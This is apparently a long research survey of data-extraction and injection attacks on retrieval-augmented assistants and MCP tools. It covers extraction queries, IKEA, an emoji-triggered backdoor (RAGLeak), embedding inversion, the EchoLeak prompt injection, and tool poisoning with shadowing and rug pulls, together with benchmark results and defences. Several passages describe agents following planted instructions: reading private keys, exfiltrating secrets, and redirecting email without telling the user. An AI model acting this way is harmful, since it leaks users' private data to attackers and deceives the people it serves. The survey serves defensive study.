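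Success rates vary widely. In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) ran an exam-style attack of this kind on four unprotected stores. It identified 28 per cent of the records in a store of emails from the energy company Enron, 84 per cent in one of web pages, 91 per cent in a question-answering dataset and 99.6 per cent in a store of European Court of Human Rights cases.

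The test used records from the private datasets, so these rates measure how often the attack recognised a record that was there. An attacker also needs to know how often it wrongly flags a record that isn't. Suppose a competitor tests 1,000 documents, ten of which are in the store. An attack that recognises 90 per cent of the stored documents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag nine correctly and about 50 incorrectly, so only about 15 per cent of its positive results would be right.

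### Making the model repeat what it retrieved

In verbatim extraction, each query has two parts. The first mentions a subject, so that the system retrieves passages related to it. The second is a request to repeat those passages. Unless the developer has told the model to keep the passages private, this can look like a reasonable request from a user. Passages can also leak without any attack. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that includes a patient's details in an answer about the side effects of radiation therapy.

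Zeng and colleagues introduced the two-part query in *The Good and the Bad* (2024). When they knew nothing about the store, they used random pieces of web text as the first part. In the same year, Qi and colleagues tested 25 customised versions of ChatGPT with their own documents in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*. All 25 leaked text within two queries. With 100 queries, the researchers recovered 41 per cent of a 77,000-word book, but only 3 per cent of a collection of about 1.57 million words. The models have since been replaced, but a large store still takes many queries to extract because each query retrieves only a few passages.

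Later attacks therefore try to avoid retrieving the same passages twice. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated the search with a freely available language model and embedding model. ALDEN, which Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, presented in May 2026, also estimates what the store is about as it goes along:

1. A small language model on the attacker's side writes a natural question from a list of starting topics, such as "diagnosis" or "insurance". The program adds a request to repeat the context.
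2. The program picks the leaked passages out of the answer and extracts their keywords. It groups similar keywords and uses the size of each group to estimate how common that topic is in the store.
3. It reduces the weight of topics that it has already asked about often, and selects new ones that lie far apart in the space of embeddings.
4. It writes several candidate questions and scores each by the estimated weight of its topics, multiplied by how much it differs from earlier questions. The best one becomes the next query.

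In step 4, the difference is 1 minus the largest overlap with any earlier question. If a candidate covers "insurance" and "diagnosis" and the closest earlier question covered "insurance" and "loan", they share one of three topics, so the difference is 2/3.

Lyu and colleagues sent 250 queries to stores of medical dialogues, Enron emails and synthetic financial documents, retrieving three passages each time. From the medical store, ALDEN obtained 574 different passages with Llama 2 7B and 636 with ChatGPT-4. The Pirates attack obtained 445 and 486, and Zeng's method 103 and 153. Both of ALDEN's additions contributed to its 574 passages with Llama 2, since choosing diverse topics alone yielded 450 and estimating the topics alone yielded 461. Giving the program the true distribution of topics improved its results only slightly over using its own estimate. A round took about 26 seconds on the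 medical store, so 250 rounds take under two hours, and the attacker's model cost about two cents to run.

Since 250 queries can retrieve at most 750 passages, 636 is 85 per cent of what was possible. But the medical dataset contains 200,000 dialogues, and if all of them were in the index, 636 passages would be only about 0.3 per cent of it. The paper also reports totals of up to 1,714 passages, including repeats, although 250 queries can return only 750 even with repeats. The counts of different passages stay below that limit, but some doubt remains about what the program counted as a passage.

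### Why the results differ so much

The most useful check on these attacks comes from Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, who ran six of them under the same conditions, with 200 queries each. They count a query as successful if more than half the words of a retrieved passage reappear in the answer in the same order. They found that a simple product approximates the result:

share leaked ≈ share of queries that trigger a leak × share of possible passages retrieved

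Retrieval and leakage are both measured as shares of the most passages that 200 queries could return. When the Pirates attack was run against Gemini 3 Flash with the Enron emails, every query triggered a leak and the queries retrieved 88.4 per cent of the possible passages. Multiplying these two rates gives 88.4 per cent, close to the measured leakage of 88.3 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3 on the same emails, only 12 per cent of queries triggered a leak, and the measured leakage was 6.8 per cent. Another attack, RAG-Thief, reached 64.4 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 but only 3.3 per cent on GPT-5.1. An attack's success rate on one model is therefore a poor guide to its success on another.

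At the pump company, 200 queries with five passages each could return at most 1,000 of the 10,000 passages. Even the best result in these tests would amount to 883 passages, about 9 per cent of the store. This could still be a serious leak, particularly if those passages contain names and phone numbers.

Newer models are not necessarily safer. Zhang and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better tend to leak more (a correlation of 0.58), and GPT-5.1 leaked 83.2 per cent of the possible Enron passages under the Pirates attack. A component that rewrites users' questions to improve retrieval also helped badly written attacks find more passages. Summarising the passages before the model sees them reduced verbatim leakage but made the answers less faithful to the documents. In ALDEN's tests, however, summarising made little difference.

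Most of these experiments use the same few public English datasets, such as medical dialogues and the Enron emails. They let the attacker query the whole store, with no access-control lists to narrow the search. They also generally don't slow down or block the attacker, who can send the full budget of queries. Lyu and colleagues tested four added defences against ALDEN (paraphrasing the query, adding noise to the embeddings, re-ranking and summarising), and most had little effect. But they acknowledge not considering built-in defences or content filters, which a commercial assistant may well have.

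### Detecting the queries

Verbatim extraction is fairly easy to detect because the query explicitly asks the assistant to repeat text. Zhang and colleagues put a language model in front of the assistant to judge each query's intent. On a store of financial texts with DeepSeek-V3, this filter cut one attack's leakage from 57.5 to 0.2 per cent, and no attack extracted more than 2 per cent. When they disguised the request as a logical or programming task, the same attack recovered 59.6 per cent despite the filter, more than the original attack had recovered without any defence. When they also blocked answers that resembled the retrieved passages too closely, 26.5 per cent still leaked.

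RAG-CT, a defence published in September 2026, ignores the wording and looks at the retrieval scores. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, observed that ordinary questions tend to match several passages about equally well, while queries seeking personal details tend to match one passage much better than the rest. They combine two measurements in an anomaly score:

*A* = α(1 − *H*) + β*M*

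Here *H* is the entropy of the scores, which is close to 1 when they are evenly spread. *M* is the gap between the best score and the second best, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights α and β determine how much each counts. The system refuses the query if *A* reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

With 100 queries against the medical store and Llama 2, RAG-CT reduced the share of Pirates queries that leaked personal information from 93 to 8 per cent. For Zeng's method, the share fell from 75 per cent to zero. Rephrasing the queries had almost no effect. However, the Pirates attack still obtained 67 different passages, compared with 212 without the defence.

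The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which is a serious omission. If a distributor asks about the repair of one pump by its serial number, one report should match far better than all others, and RAG-CT could mistake this for an attack. The paper also does not test RAG-CT against ALDEN or the harmless-looking questions used in implicit extraction, even though ALDEN has the same lead researcher.

The two papers also report very different leak rates without a defence. The Pirates attack leaked personal information in 93 per cent of queries in the RAG-CT paper but 8.8 per cent in the ALDEN paper, although both used the same medical dataset and a small Llama 2 model. The RAG-CT paper counts more kinds of information as personal, which may explain part of the gap. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) identifies the lack of common experimental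 settings as a general obstacle to comparing such results.

### Rebuilding the collection from ordinary questions

Implicit extraction uses ordinary questions instead of suspicious requests. A competitor could ask the pump company's assistant hundreds of sensible questions about seals, bearings and motors, none of which would break a rule on its own, then use the saved answers to build a rival assistant.

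Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, automated this with an attack called IKEA, short for Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack. The attacker knows only the store's general subject. A language model suggests varied terms related to it, and the program turns one into a natural question and saves the answer. It then looks for a new term that is close to the answer but as far as possible from the question just asked:

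choose *w* to minimise *s*(*w*, *q*), subject to *s*(*w*, *y*) ≥ γ · *s*(*q*, *y*)

In this formula, *s* is the similarity of two embeddings, *q* is the question, *y* is the answer and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If a question about worn seals brings an answer that mentions pumps running dry, the next question might be about dry-running sensors. The condition keeps the search near material that the store evidently contains, while minimising the similarity to *q* moves it towards new material. When the assistant refuses to answer or starts repeating itself, the program starts again from another term that doesn't resemble earlier failures.

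Wang and colleagues tested IKEA with Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 on five datasets, ranging in size from 1,270 entries about Pokémon to 5.33 million passages of general knowledge. The defences included a check of each query's intent, a keyword filter, an instruction to the model not to leak, and a filter that blocked answers that overlapped too much with the documents. The researchers report that IKEA evaded these defences and extracted over 91 per cent of text chunks with a 96 per cent success rate. The 91 per cent figure can describe only a small dataset or the share of passages within reach of the questions asked, because 91 per cent of the largest dataset is almost five million passages, more than any practical number of questions would return.

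More convincingly, they built a substitute assistant from the extracted answers, and it came close to the original on multiple-choice and open questions. To check that the knowledge came from the document store, they also compared extraction with and without the store and tested recent material the models had not seen in training. Attackers often have trouble identifying the source too, because an answer mixes private facts with information from the model's training. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* addresses this by comparing the assistant's answers with those of an ordinary language model and training a classifier to pick out the private parts. The method was more than 90 per cent accurate on stores limited to one field.

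IKEA did much worse in the LeakDojo tests, where it recovered between 1 and 31 per cent of the possible passages with 200 queries. This is partly because a passage counts as recovered only if more than half of its words reappear, while IKEA is designed to extract the content in any wording. But the intent filter also reduced its leakage from 13.6 to 0.3 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its questions look harmless. LeakDojo models every attack as a question plus an instruction, so its version of IKEA may have been easier to detect than the original.

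Limiting the number of questions is the obvious defence, because it does not depend on recognising a bad one. Suppose an attacker's questions retrieve five passages each, more or less at random, from the pump company's 10,000. After *n* questions, the share retrieved at least once is about

1 − e^(−5*n*/10,000)

With 250 questions this figure is 12 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent takes about 4,600. A limit of 50 questions a day would spread them over three months, but an attacker with ten accounts would need only about nine days, and one who wanted only the passages about a single customer would need far fewer questions. A company would have to monitor what related accounts obtain over time. There is little research on this. Of the 56 papers in Xu and colleagues' survey that are mainly about defences, only two address the recovery of unknown material across many queries.

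### A model trained to leak

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) requires a more powerful attacker, one who supplies the language model. A company that runs its own assistant may download a model that a stranger has adapted to medical or legal work. The paper showed how such a model could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off.

Researchers fine-tuned small models on examples of which 60 per cent were normal. In the other 40 per cent, the user's question ended with a certain emoji, and the models learned to respond to it by outputting the retrieved passages in a scrambled but reversible form. Once a company has installed such a model, the attacker asks it a question ending with the emoji and unscrambles the answer with another language model. Ordinary users see nothing unusual, and in the experiments the quality of normal answers hardly changed.

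With three models of about 3 billion parameters and three retrieved passages per question, the attack succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of cases on medical dialogues, 58 to 73 per cent on Enron emails and 86 to 88 per cent on computer code. The attack counted as successful if the recovered text resembled the retrieved passages closely enough, so these figures do not measure how much of the whole document store was extracted. The figures for code overstate the attack's effect, since unmodified models already met the same criterion in 40 to 44 per cent of cases, presumably because a normal answer to a programming question resembles the code it draws on.

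Filters that compare the answer with the documents blocked every plain-text copy but missed the scrambled version. Across three detectors, RAGLeak's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. Further training on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor either. The experiments did not include detectors designed to find scrambled text, and Chen and colleagues say they tested only one way of scrambling and did not cover the full range of access controls. The attacker still needs access to the assistant, and filtering documents by access rights before retrieval would limit what the model could leak. A company's most direct precaution is to be careful about where it gets its models.

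### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

Stolen embeddings can reveal the text they were made from, even though they look like meaningless lists of numbers. It is therefore a mistake for a company to protect its embeddings less carefully than its documents. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. Their program then computes the embedding of the guess, compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess to bring the two closer, repeating these steps many times. It recovered 92 per cent of texts exactly when they were 32 word pieces long, or roughly one or two sentences.

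A chunk of several paragraphs is harder to recover exactly from its embedding than a short text. The attacker also needs access to the same embedding model, although many companies use one that anyone can download or rent. In a simple system, the index stores each chunk beside its embedding, so a thief who copies the index gets the text without needing inversion. Inversion matters more when a company keeps the text on its own systems and sends only the embeddings elsewhere. Limits on questions to the assistant do not help, since the attacker never asks it anything. The company has to protect the embeddings as it would the documents.

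### Changing what the system retrieves

Other defences alter the retrieval or the documents so that the answers reveal less about any one record. The strictest use differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record. For two stores *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of outputs *O*, a method *M* must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, one record can multiply the probability of a given output by at most about 2.7 when ε = 1. When ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak, even if the method works well in practice.

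Yao and colleagues compared two such methods with their own, random projection. Their method multiplies every embedding in the store, and the embedding of each question, by the same secret random matrix. This shortens the embeddings while roughly preserving which texts are similar. The first of the other two methods also projects the embeddings, then adds noise to them. The second splits the store into parts, uses each part to generate a candidate for the next word, and chooses among the candidates by a noisy vote. The table gives the results on the human rights cases under repeated queries. F1 measures how closely the answers match the correct ones, with a maximum of 100.

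| Method | Leakage, Llama 3 1B | F1, Llama 3 1B | Leakage, Qwen3 4B | F1, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 37.9% | 97.2 | 21.3% | 97.3 |
| Random projection | 2.2% | 66.7 | 2.1% | 95.4 |
| Noise on embeddings, ε = 10 | 2.2% | 54.1 | 17.1% | 86.4 |
| Noisy voting, ε = 10 | 2.1% | 42.4 | 2.9% | 93.5 |

Every method greatly reduced the smaller model's accuracy. With the larger model, random projection and voting reduced accuracy only slightly, but voting took 259 seconds per answer on this dataset, compared with about 8 for an unprotected system. The noise method leaked 25.4 per cent with the larger model at ε = 1, more than with no protection, even though this was the most private setting.

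Random projection did best overall and brought membership inference below 1 per cent on all four datasets, but it offers no formal guarantee. Yao and colleagues argue that it works because the projection sometimes replaces the best match with a similar passage. This explanation is incomplete, because the similar passage is also private and a model could repeat it just as easily.

Yao and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt over up to 200 queries. These recovered 60 and 75 per cent of chunks from an unprotected store, and 3 and 0 per cent from one that used random projection. With no document store, the attacks still scored 30 and 37 per cent on the same measure. The dataset comes from Wikipedia, which the model had probably seen in training, so part of the apparent leakage did not come from the store. They excluded embedding inversion from their tests, so a company can't assume that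 random projection protects stolen embeddings.

Another approach is to have a language model write synthetic documents that preserve the general content of the private ones, and to let the assistant search only those. Xu and colleagues' survey includes a version with differential privacy, in which the only loss of privacy occurs when the company creates the documents, however many questions follow. This could suit the distributors' assistant, since a synthetic report can explain why seals fail without naming a customer, but it would be useless to a clerk who needs to know what a particular customer is owed. Synthetic documents can also reproduce details from the originals, and Yao and colleagues cite research showing that synthetic data alone does not fully prevent leakage.

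### When a planted document sends the data out

In all these attacks, the attacker either queries the assistant or has stolen something from it. An outsider with no access can instead use indirect prompt injection, planting a document that the assistant will retrieve for a legitimate user.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, described it in June 2025 in *Breaking down "EchoLeak"*. The demonstration worked as follows:

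1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. Their wording suggests that they are meant for the human reader and never mentions an AI system, which got them past Microsoft's detector for prompt injection.
2. The email covers many subjects that employees often ask about. Each part becomes a separate chunk with its own embedding, so one of them has a good chance of matching a future question.
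3. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal documents that the employee is entitled to read.
4. The instructions tell the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and include it in the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed one of the ways of writing them.
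5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. A security rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but these included Microsoft services that could be made to fetch a page from elsewhere. The request passed through one of them to the attacker's server, carrying the data with it.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to install an update. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

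EchoLeak is a vulnerability report, so it provides no success rate, but it shows a complete route out of a widely used product with several defences, which the laboratory studies cannot show. The researchers had to get past the injection detector, the link filter and the rule on images, and blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the leak even after the model had followed the injected instructions. As in Bhatt and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob, checking only the employee's permissions would not have helped. Bhatt and colleagues' stricter rule would have worked only if the system had recognised the sender of a retrieved email, or the server behind an image, as a participant. A company can also keep mail from outside senders out of the searches that retrieve internal documents, but the assistant then cannot use a customer's email and the customer's contract in the same answer.

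## Experiments on poisoned tools that instruct the model

**Tool poisoning** means placing instructions to the model in a tool's description, parameter schema or results. The host usually puts tool descriptions in the context before the user has typed anything, whereas a planted document such as the EchoLeak email reaches the model only when it resembles something a user asks about.

Suppose the clerk at the pump company adds a fourth MCP server to her assistant, a free currency converter from a public directory. The mail, repository and database servers are trustworthy, but whoever runs the converter can now write text that the model reads alongside the clerk's requests.

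### Three places where a server's text reaches the model

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where a server's text enters the model's context: a tool's description, its schema and its results. The model reads the description while it plans, so a poisoned description can add a step to the plan, such as opening a certain file before sending any mail. It reads the schema, which explains each argument, while it fills in a call. If a currency converter's schema has a spare field called "reference" and explains that the customer's record belongs there, the model may send the record to the converter's owner along with the amount to convert. The model reads the result after the call, while deciding what to do next, so an attacker could add a line below the exchange rate telling it to look up other customers.

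A tool's result can affect the model only after the model calls the tool, but its description can influence every request the clerk makes, even those unrelated to currencies. The protocol doesn't limit the length or content of a description. Legitimate descriptions also contain instructions, such as to look up a customer's number before requesting an order, so the model has good reason to follow instructions it finds in a description.

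### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a small company that develops security software for AI agents, named the attack in its *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025. Its researchers connected Cursor, a programming application with a built-in agent, to a server offering a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files first and pass their contents in a spare text field. One file typically holds credentials for other MCP servers, and the other holds a private key for logging in to remote computers. The agent read both files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show everything in the spare field.

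In a second experiment, the user never needed the malicious tool. The researchers also connected Cursor to a trusted mail server, and this time they wrote in the adding tool's description that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email somebody else, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address and did not mention the change.

Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It works because the model has to read all the descriptions together to choose a tool, and nothing prevents one tool's description from affecting how the model uses another. At the pump company, the converter's description could redirect the clerk's quotations even if she never converted a currency. The mail server's log would show ordinary emails from an authorised client and the converter's log would show no calls, so an investigator who looked only at the calls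 would have no reason to suspect the converter.

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) presented the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA later cited. It combined shadowing with a rug pull, a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. The malicious server offered a fact of the day. On its second launch, it replaced its harmless description with instructions to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the list of chats the model had read earlier. The user still had to approve each message, but the dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name. A long run of spaces also pushed the stolen text past the right edge of the window, so the message appeared to be just "Hi".

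WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the attack, because the user's own account sent the message. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped it either, because the server only supplied text.

The researchers then removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message, which reached the model as a tool result. This attack also worked, but the agent leaked the user's contacts only after the researchers rewrote the message to look like the end of one record in the list of chats. They suggested that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, or that results are less prominent in the context.

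These demonstrations show that the attack was possible in 2025, mostly in one application, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. Other applications shared the weakness in Cursor's approval step. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP applications and found that five did not check tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long ones.

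### Measuring how often models comply

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large attempt to measure the problem. They wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total, although their breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497 cases. Each case combines an ordinary request with a poisoned tool added to the server's real ones. They recorded which tool the model tried to call and with what arguments.

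| What the poisoned description does | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts a request for the poisoned tool's own function | The user asks for the time, and the model reads a private key | 36.7% |
| Adds a harmful action to an unrelated request | The user asks for a new file, and the model reads a private key | 26.7% |
| Changes an argument of a legitimate call | The user's email goes to a different address | 46.7% |

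Changing an argument probably works best because the model still calls the tool that the user's request requires. Across 20 models and settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5 per cent of cases on average and in 72.8 per cent with OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable. Even the model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explicitly refused in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request as if the poisoned text were not there. This is less reassuring than a refusal, since slightly different wording might have worked.

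Wang and colleagues also moved attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, into tool descriptions. On a small Qwen model these succeeded in at most 0.1 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 42 per cent for attacks written for descriptions. An instruction in a result only needs to state an action, but one in a description also has to specify when to act, and it works better with a plausible reason. The researchers think results are more prominent than descriptions because they are the newest text in the context. Invariant Labs guessed the opposite. The comparison doesn't settle which is right, because the InjecAgent attacks didn't specify when to act, but it shows that a model's score against poisoned results is a poor guide to how it handles poisoned descriptions.

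An attack in MCPTox succeeds when the model calls a legitimate tool in a way that would carry out the harmful action. This definition can overstate the damage, because the researchers do not check whether any data reaches an attacker. It can also understate the damage, because a call to the poisoned tool itself counts as a failed attack, even though it can leak data, such as a customer's record placed in the converter's "reference" field. The researchers count such calls as failures because they consider them easy to notice. These calls made up 18.9 per cent of the failures that the researchers broke down.

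### Letting a program write the description

People wrote the MCPTox attacks with some help from language models, and did not adapt them to any particular defence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, automated the work for attacks in which the poisoned tool stays unused and the model calls a more powerful, legitimate tool instead. Their program uses three language models:

1. An attacking model writes five versions of the poisoned description.
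2. A second model plays the agent and receives several ordinary requests. A version earns one point for each request that leads to a call to the attacker's chosen tool, and half a point if the agent calls the poisoned tool.
3. A third model inspects each version for signs of malice. If it flags one, that version loses half as many points as there are requests.
4. The best version returns to the attacking model with a list of its failures and the inspector's reasons. The program repeats this for up to three rounds, or stops early if a version works on nearly every request.

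The penalty favours versions that the inspector doesn't notice. With five requests, a version that succeeds on four but is noticed scores 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, while an unnoticed version that succeeds on two scores 2.

Li and colleagues tested the finished descriptions on 12 models and settings. The highest success rate was 84.2 per cent, on GPT-3.5-turbo, an already old model, compared with 48.2 per cent for the handwritten MCPTox cases. This comparison is shaky because the MCPTox paper reports success rates of only 1 to 7 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo on this type of attack, even though the two teams share members. The results for DeepSeek-V3 are a better guide, since the two papers report similar rates for the handwritten cases. On that model, the program raised the rate from 44.8 to 78.4 per cent. On DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain was less than two percentage points.

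The gain in stealth is more believable. A scanner called AI-Infra-Guard, running on o1-mini, flagged 17 per cent of the handwritten descriptions and 1 per cent of the program-written ones. A stricter detector flagged 77 and 31 per cent respectively. The lowest detection rate, 0.3 per cent, came from AI-Infra-Guard running on a small Qwen model, so it reflects the weakness of that model as well as how well the descriptions were disguised. But an attacker can usually run the same scanners as the defender and keep rewriting a description until the scanners no longer flag it.

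### Waiting for the right moment

A poisoned tool can wait for a trigger before it acts. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool description that contains instructions for the model to wait until the user types a common phrase, such as "thank you", and then forward the whole conversation. The trigger could also be the name of a secret project or text in the typical format of a password, so that the attack begins only when there is something worth stealing. A short trial of the server would probably not reveal the attack.

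In that attack the suspicious text is there from the start, and a careful reader could find it. A rug pull leaves nothing to find at installation. At least one real mail server has behaved this way, stealing messages after fifteen clean versions, according to Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*. They go a step further and leave the description harmless for good. Their malicious server changes only its results, after a number of honest answers. If *r*ₜ is the honest result of call *t*, and *A* is the attacker's alteration, the server returns

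*r*ₜ when *t* < *N*, and *A*(*r*ₜ) when *t* ≥ *N*

With *N* = 10, the currency converter would give correct rates for the first nine calls and false rates from the tenth onwards. Anyone who tested it with five conversions, or read its description every day, would approve it.

The researchers built 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories, and tested six models on them. On average, the attacks succeeded in 69.5 per cent of the sessions in which the model received an altered result. The success rate was lowest against GPT-5, at 60.2 per cent, and highest against GPT-4.1, at 74.1 per cent.

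These averages combine different harms. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or repository, models accepted it in 80 to 95 per cent of sessions. When it returned nothing, the attack succeeded in at least 94 per cent, because no model can supply data that the server withholds. Attempts to make the model fetch secrets, such as keys, in a single step succeeded in only 5 to 11 per cent. Success rates for attempts that collected information in small pieces over many calls ranged from zero with GPT-5 to 54.8 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8. The models were good at ignoring suspicious orders in a result but poor at doubting its facts. A model with only one source for an exchange rate has little basis for doubting it, so most of the 69.5 per cent reflects dependence on a dishonest server rather than obedience to hidden instructions.

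Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the high rate to the honest phase, which they believe makes the model more susceptible to the later attack. They haven't shown this, which would require running the same attacks with and without an honest phase, and they leave a comparison of different starting points to future work. They do show that waiting defeats any check that ends before the attack begins. But waiting also helps the defender, because a monitor can compare later answers with the honest ones. Their own monitor did this and reduced the success rate to 42.7 per cent.

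Better evidence exists for the effect of a claim that the user already trusts a tool. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) planted a malicious tool that supposedly reported on the computer's status. The model went along with the attack at least in part in 90.6 per cent of trials. A label instructing the model to inspect the tool's code first, and not to use the tool if it couldn't, cut this to 9.4 per cent. Han then added a false entry to the agent's long-term memory, as an attacker with write access might, stating that the user had approved the tool and that no review was necessary. The rate rose to 61.7 per cent, even with the label still in place.

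### From a harmful call to a stolen secret

In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace presented the most thorough test so far. Earlier benchmarks mostly measured whether a model tried to make a harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli wanted to know whether the call ran, whether anything was stolen, and whether the software around the model made a difference. That software is usually a framework, a library of ready-made code for building agents.

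The experiments covered 11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's programming interface without a framework as a baseline, which is included in the reported total of 12. They combined each of the 12 with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 combinations. In each combination, the agent received a harmless request and was connected to two MCP servers. A legitimate server offered tools for reading and writing files and for contacting websites, and a malicious one supplied the poisoned text. A folder the agent could read contained a unique made-up secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's computer and logged every request it received. If the secret appeared in that log, it had been stolen, regardless of what the model or framework reported.

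The results exclude 237 combinations that had errors and 268 that did not run, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. Of the 9,215 valid results, 2,113 (22.9 per cent) counted as vulnerable.

| Strongest evidence of harm | Combinations | Share of vulnerable results | Share of valid results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the attacker's server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
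| A harmful call ran, but nothing reached the attacker's server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

A study could accurately report a success rate of 23, 8 or 3 per cent from the same experiment, depending on whether it counted harmful calls, contacts with the attacker or thefts.

The lowest figure is a minimum, however. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases in the last row, the model put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools were dummies that recorded the call and sent nothing on, so no theft could have appeared in the log. A real malicious server would have kept whatever the call contained. The true theft rate for these scenarios is between 3 per cent and about 14 per cent, the rate if all 1,067 calls had contained the secret. The published totals don't narrow it further. In another 290 cases the model read the file but didn't send it anywhere.

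The measurements are reliable. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second run of the whole experiment changed the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Plain English instructions in a description succeeded in about 29 per cent of cases, while instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded in 66 per cent. Instructions in invisible characters never worked. All the scenarios were single requests, so the experiment does not cover attacks that build up over a long conversation.

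### What the frameworks and their makers do about it

None of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions. Nine of the 12 set-ups, including the baseline without a framework, had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent.

The three exceptions differed by accident. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6 per cent because it refuses to connect two servers that offer tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server had copied a tool name from the honest one, so 250 attacks failed before reaching the model. Of the remaining 492 combinations, 123 succeeded, or 25 per cent, the same rate as elsewhere. AG2 had a rate of 4.6 per cent because its software rarely carried out the outgoing call that the model had requested. The rate for smolagents was higher, at 34.4 per cent. It presents tools to the model as program code, and Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that this bypasses training aimed at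 the usual format.

Across the nine similar set-ups, success rates for individual models varied more than the averages did. The rate varied by 36.5 percentage points with Llama 4 Maverick and by about 10 with the median model. The choice of framework can therefore matter for a particular product, even though no framework is reliably safer than the others.

Huang and colleagues instead conclude from tests of seven applications that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. But they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six of the seven, so they could not compare the two effects. They also tested finished applications, which may add their own approval dialogs and checks, whereas frameworks leave those to the developer.

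To test whether a simple check would help, Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that searches tool descriptions for typical instruction patterns, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios, all through the instruction patterns. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, six because they recommended another tool on the same server, as a helpful description should. At that rate, a company with 40 harmless tools would have to review about three false alarms. The scanner missed attacks that were placed outside the description, written in another language or worded like a company policy.

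The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of LangChain, the most popular framework in the study, replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. The maintainers of the MCP development kit said that the host should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. Microsoft replied that an attack on its AutoGen framework requires the attacker to already control a server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack said that users have to vet MCP servers like any other outside service, though it agreed to explain the risk more clearly.

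Each of these answers is defensible. A library can't easily distinguish a malicious instruction from a helpful one, as the scanner's false alarms show. But together the answers don't provide a working defence, so in practice the model has to resist the attack by itself. Reviewing calls is of little use when the dialog hides the stolen text, and a server's description can change the day after someone vets it.

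### What counts as a successful attack

In August 2026, Ahmed and Abbas of Bahria University published *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, an audit of their own experiment on poisoned tool descriptions. They had run four small models through 10,200 trials with clean and poisoned descriptions. Their scoring program could label a trial a successful attack only if the description was poisoned, and it then required little more than the use of two tools. As a result, successful attacks seemed to occur only with poisoned descriptions. If a model read an inventory and sent a report, exactly as the user had asked, the program scored it as harmless with a clean description and as compromised with a poisoned one.

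They then rescored the results without telling the program which descriptions were poisoned. Of 70 trials labelled as successful or attempted attacks, 58 turned out to be authorised work. Three verified transfers of protected data remained, along with one message that went to an unauthorised recipient but did not contain the data. All four came from one model, Qwen2.5 7B.

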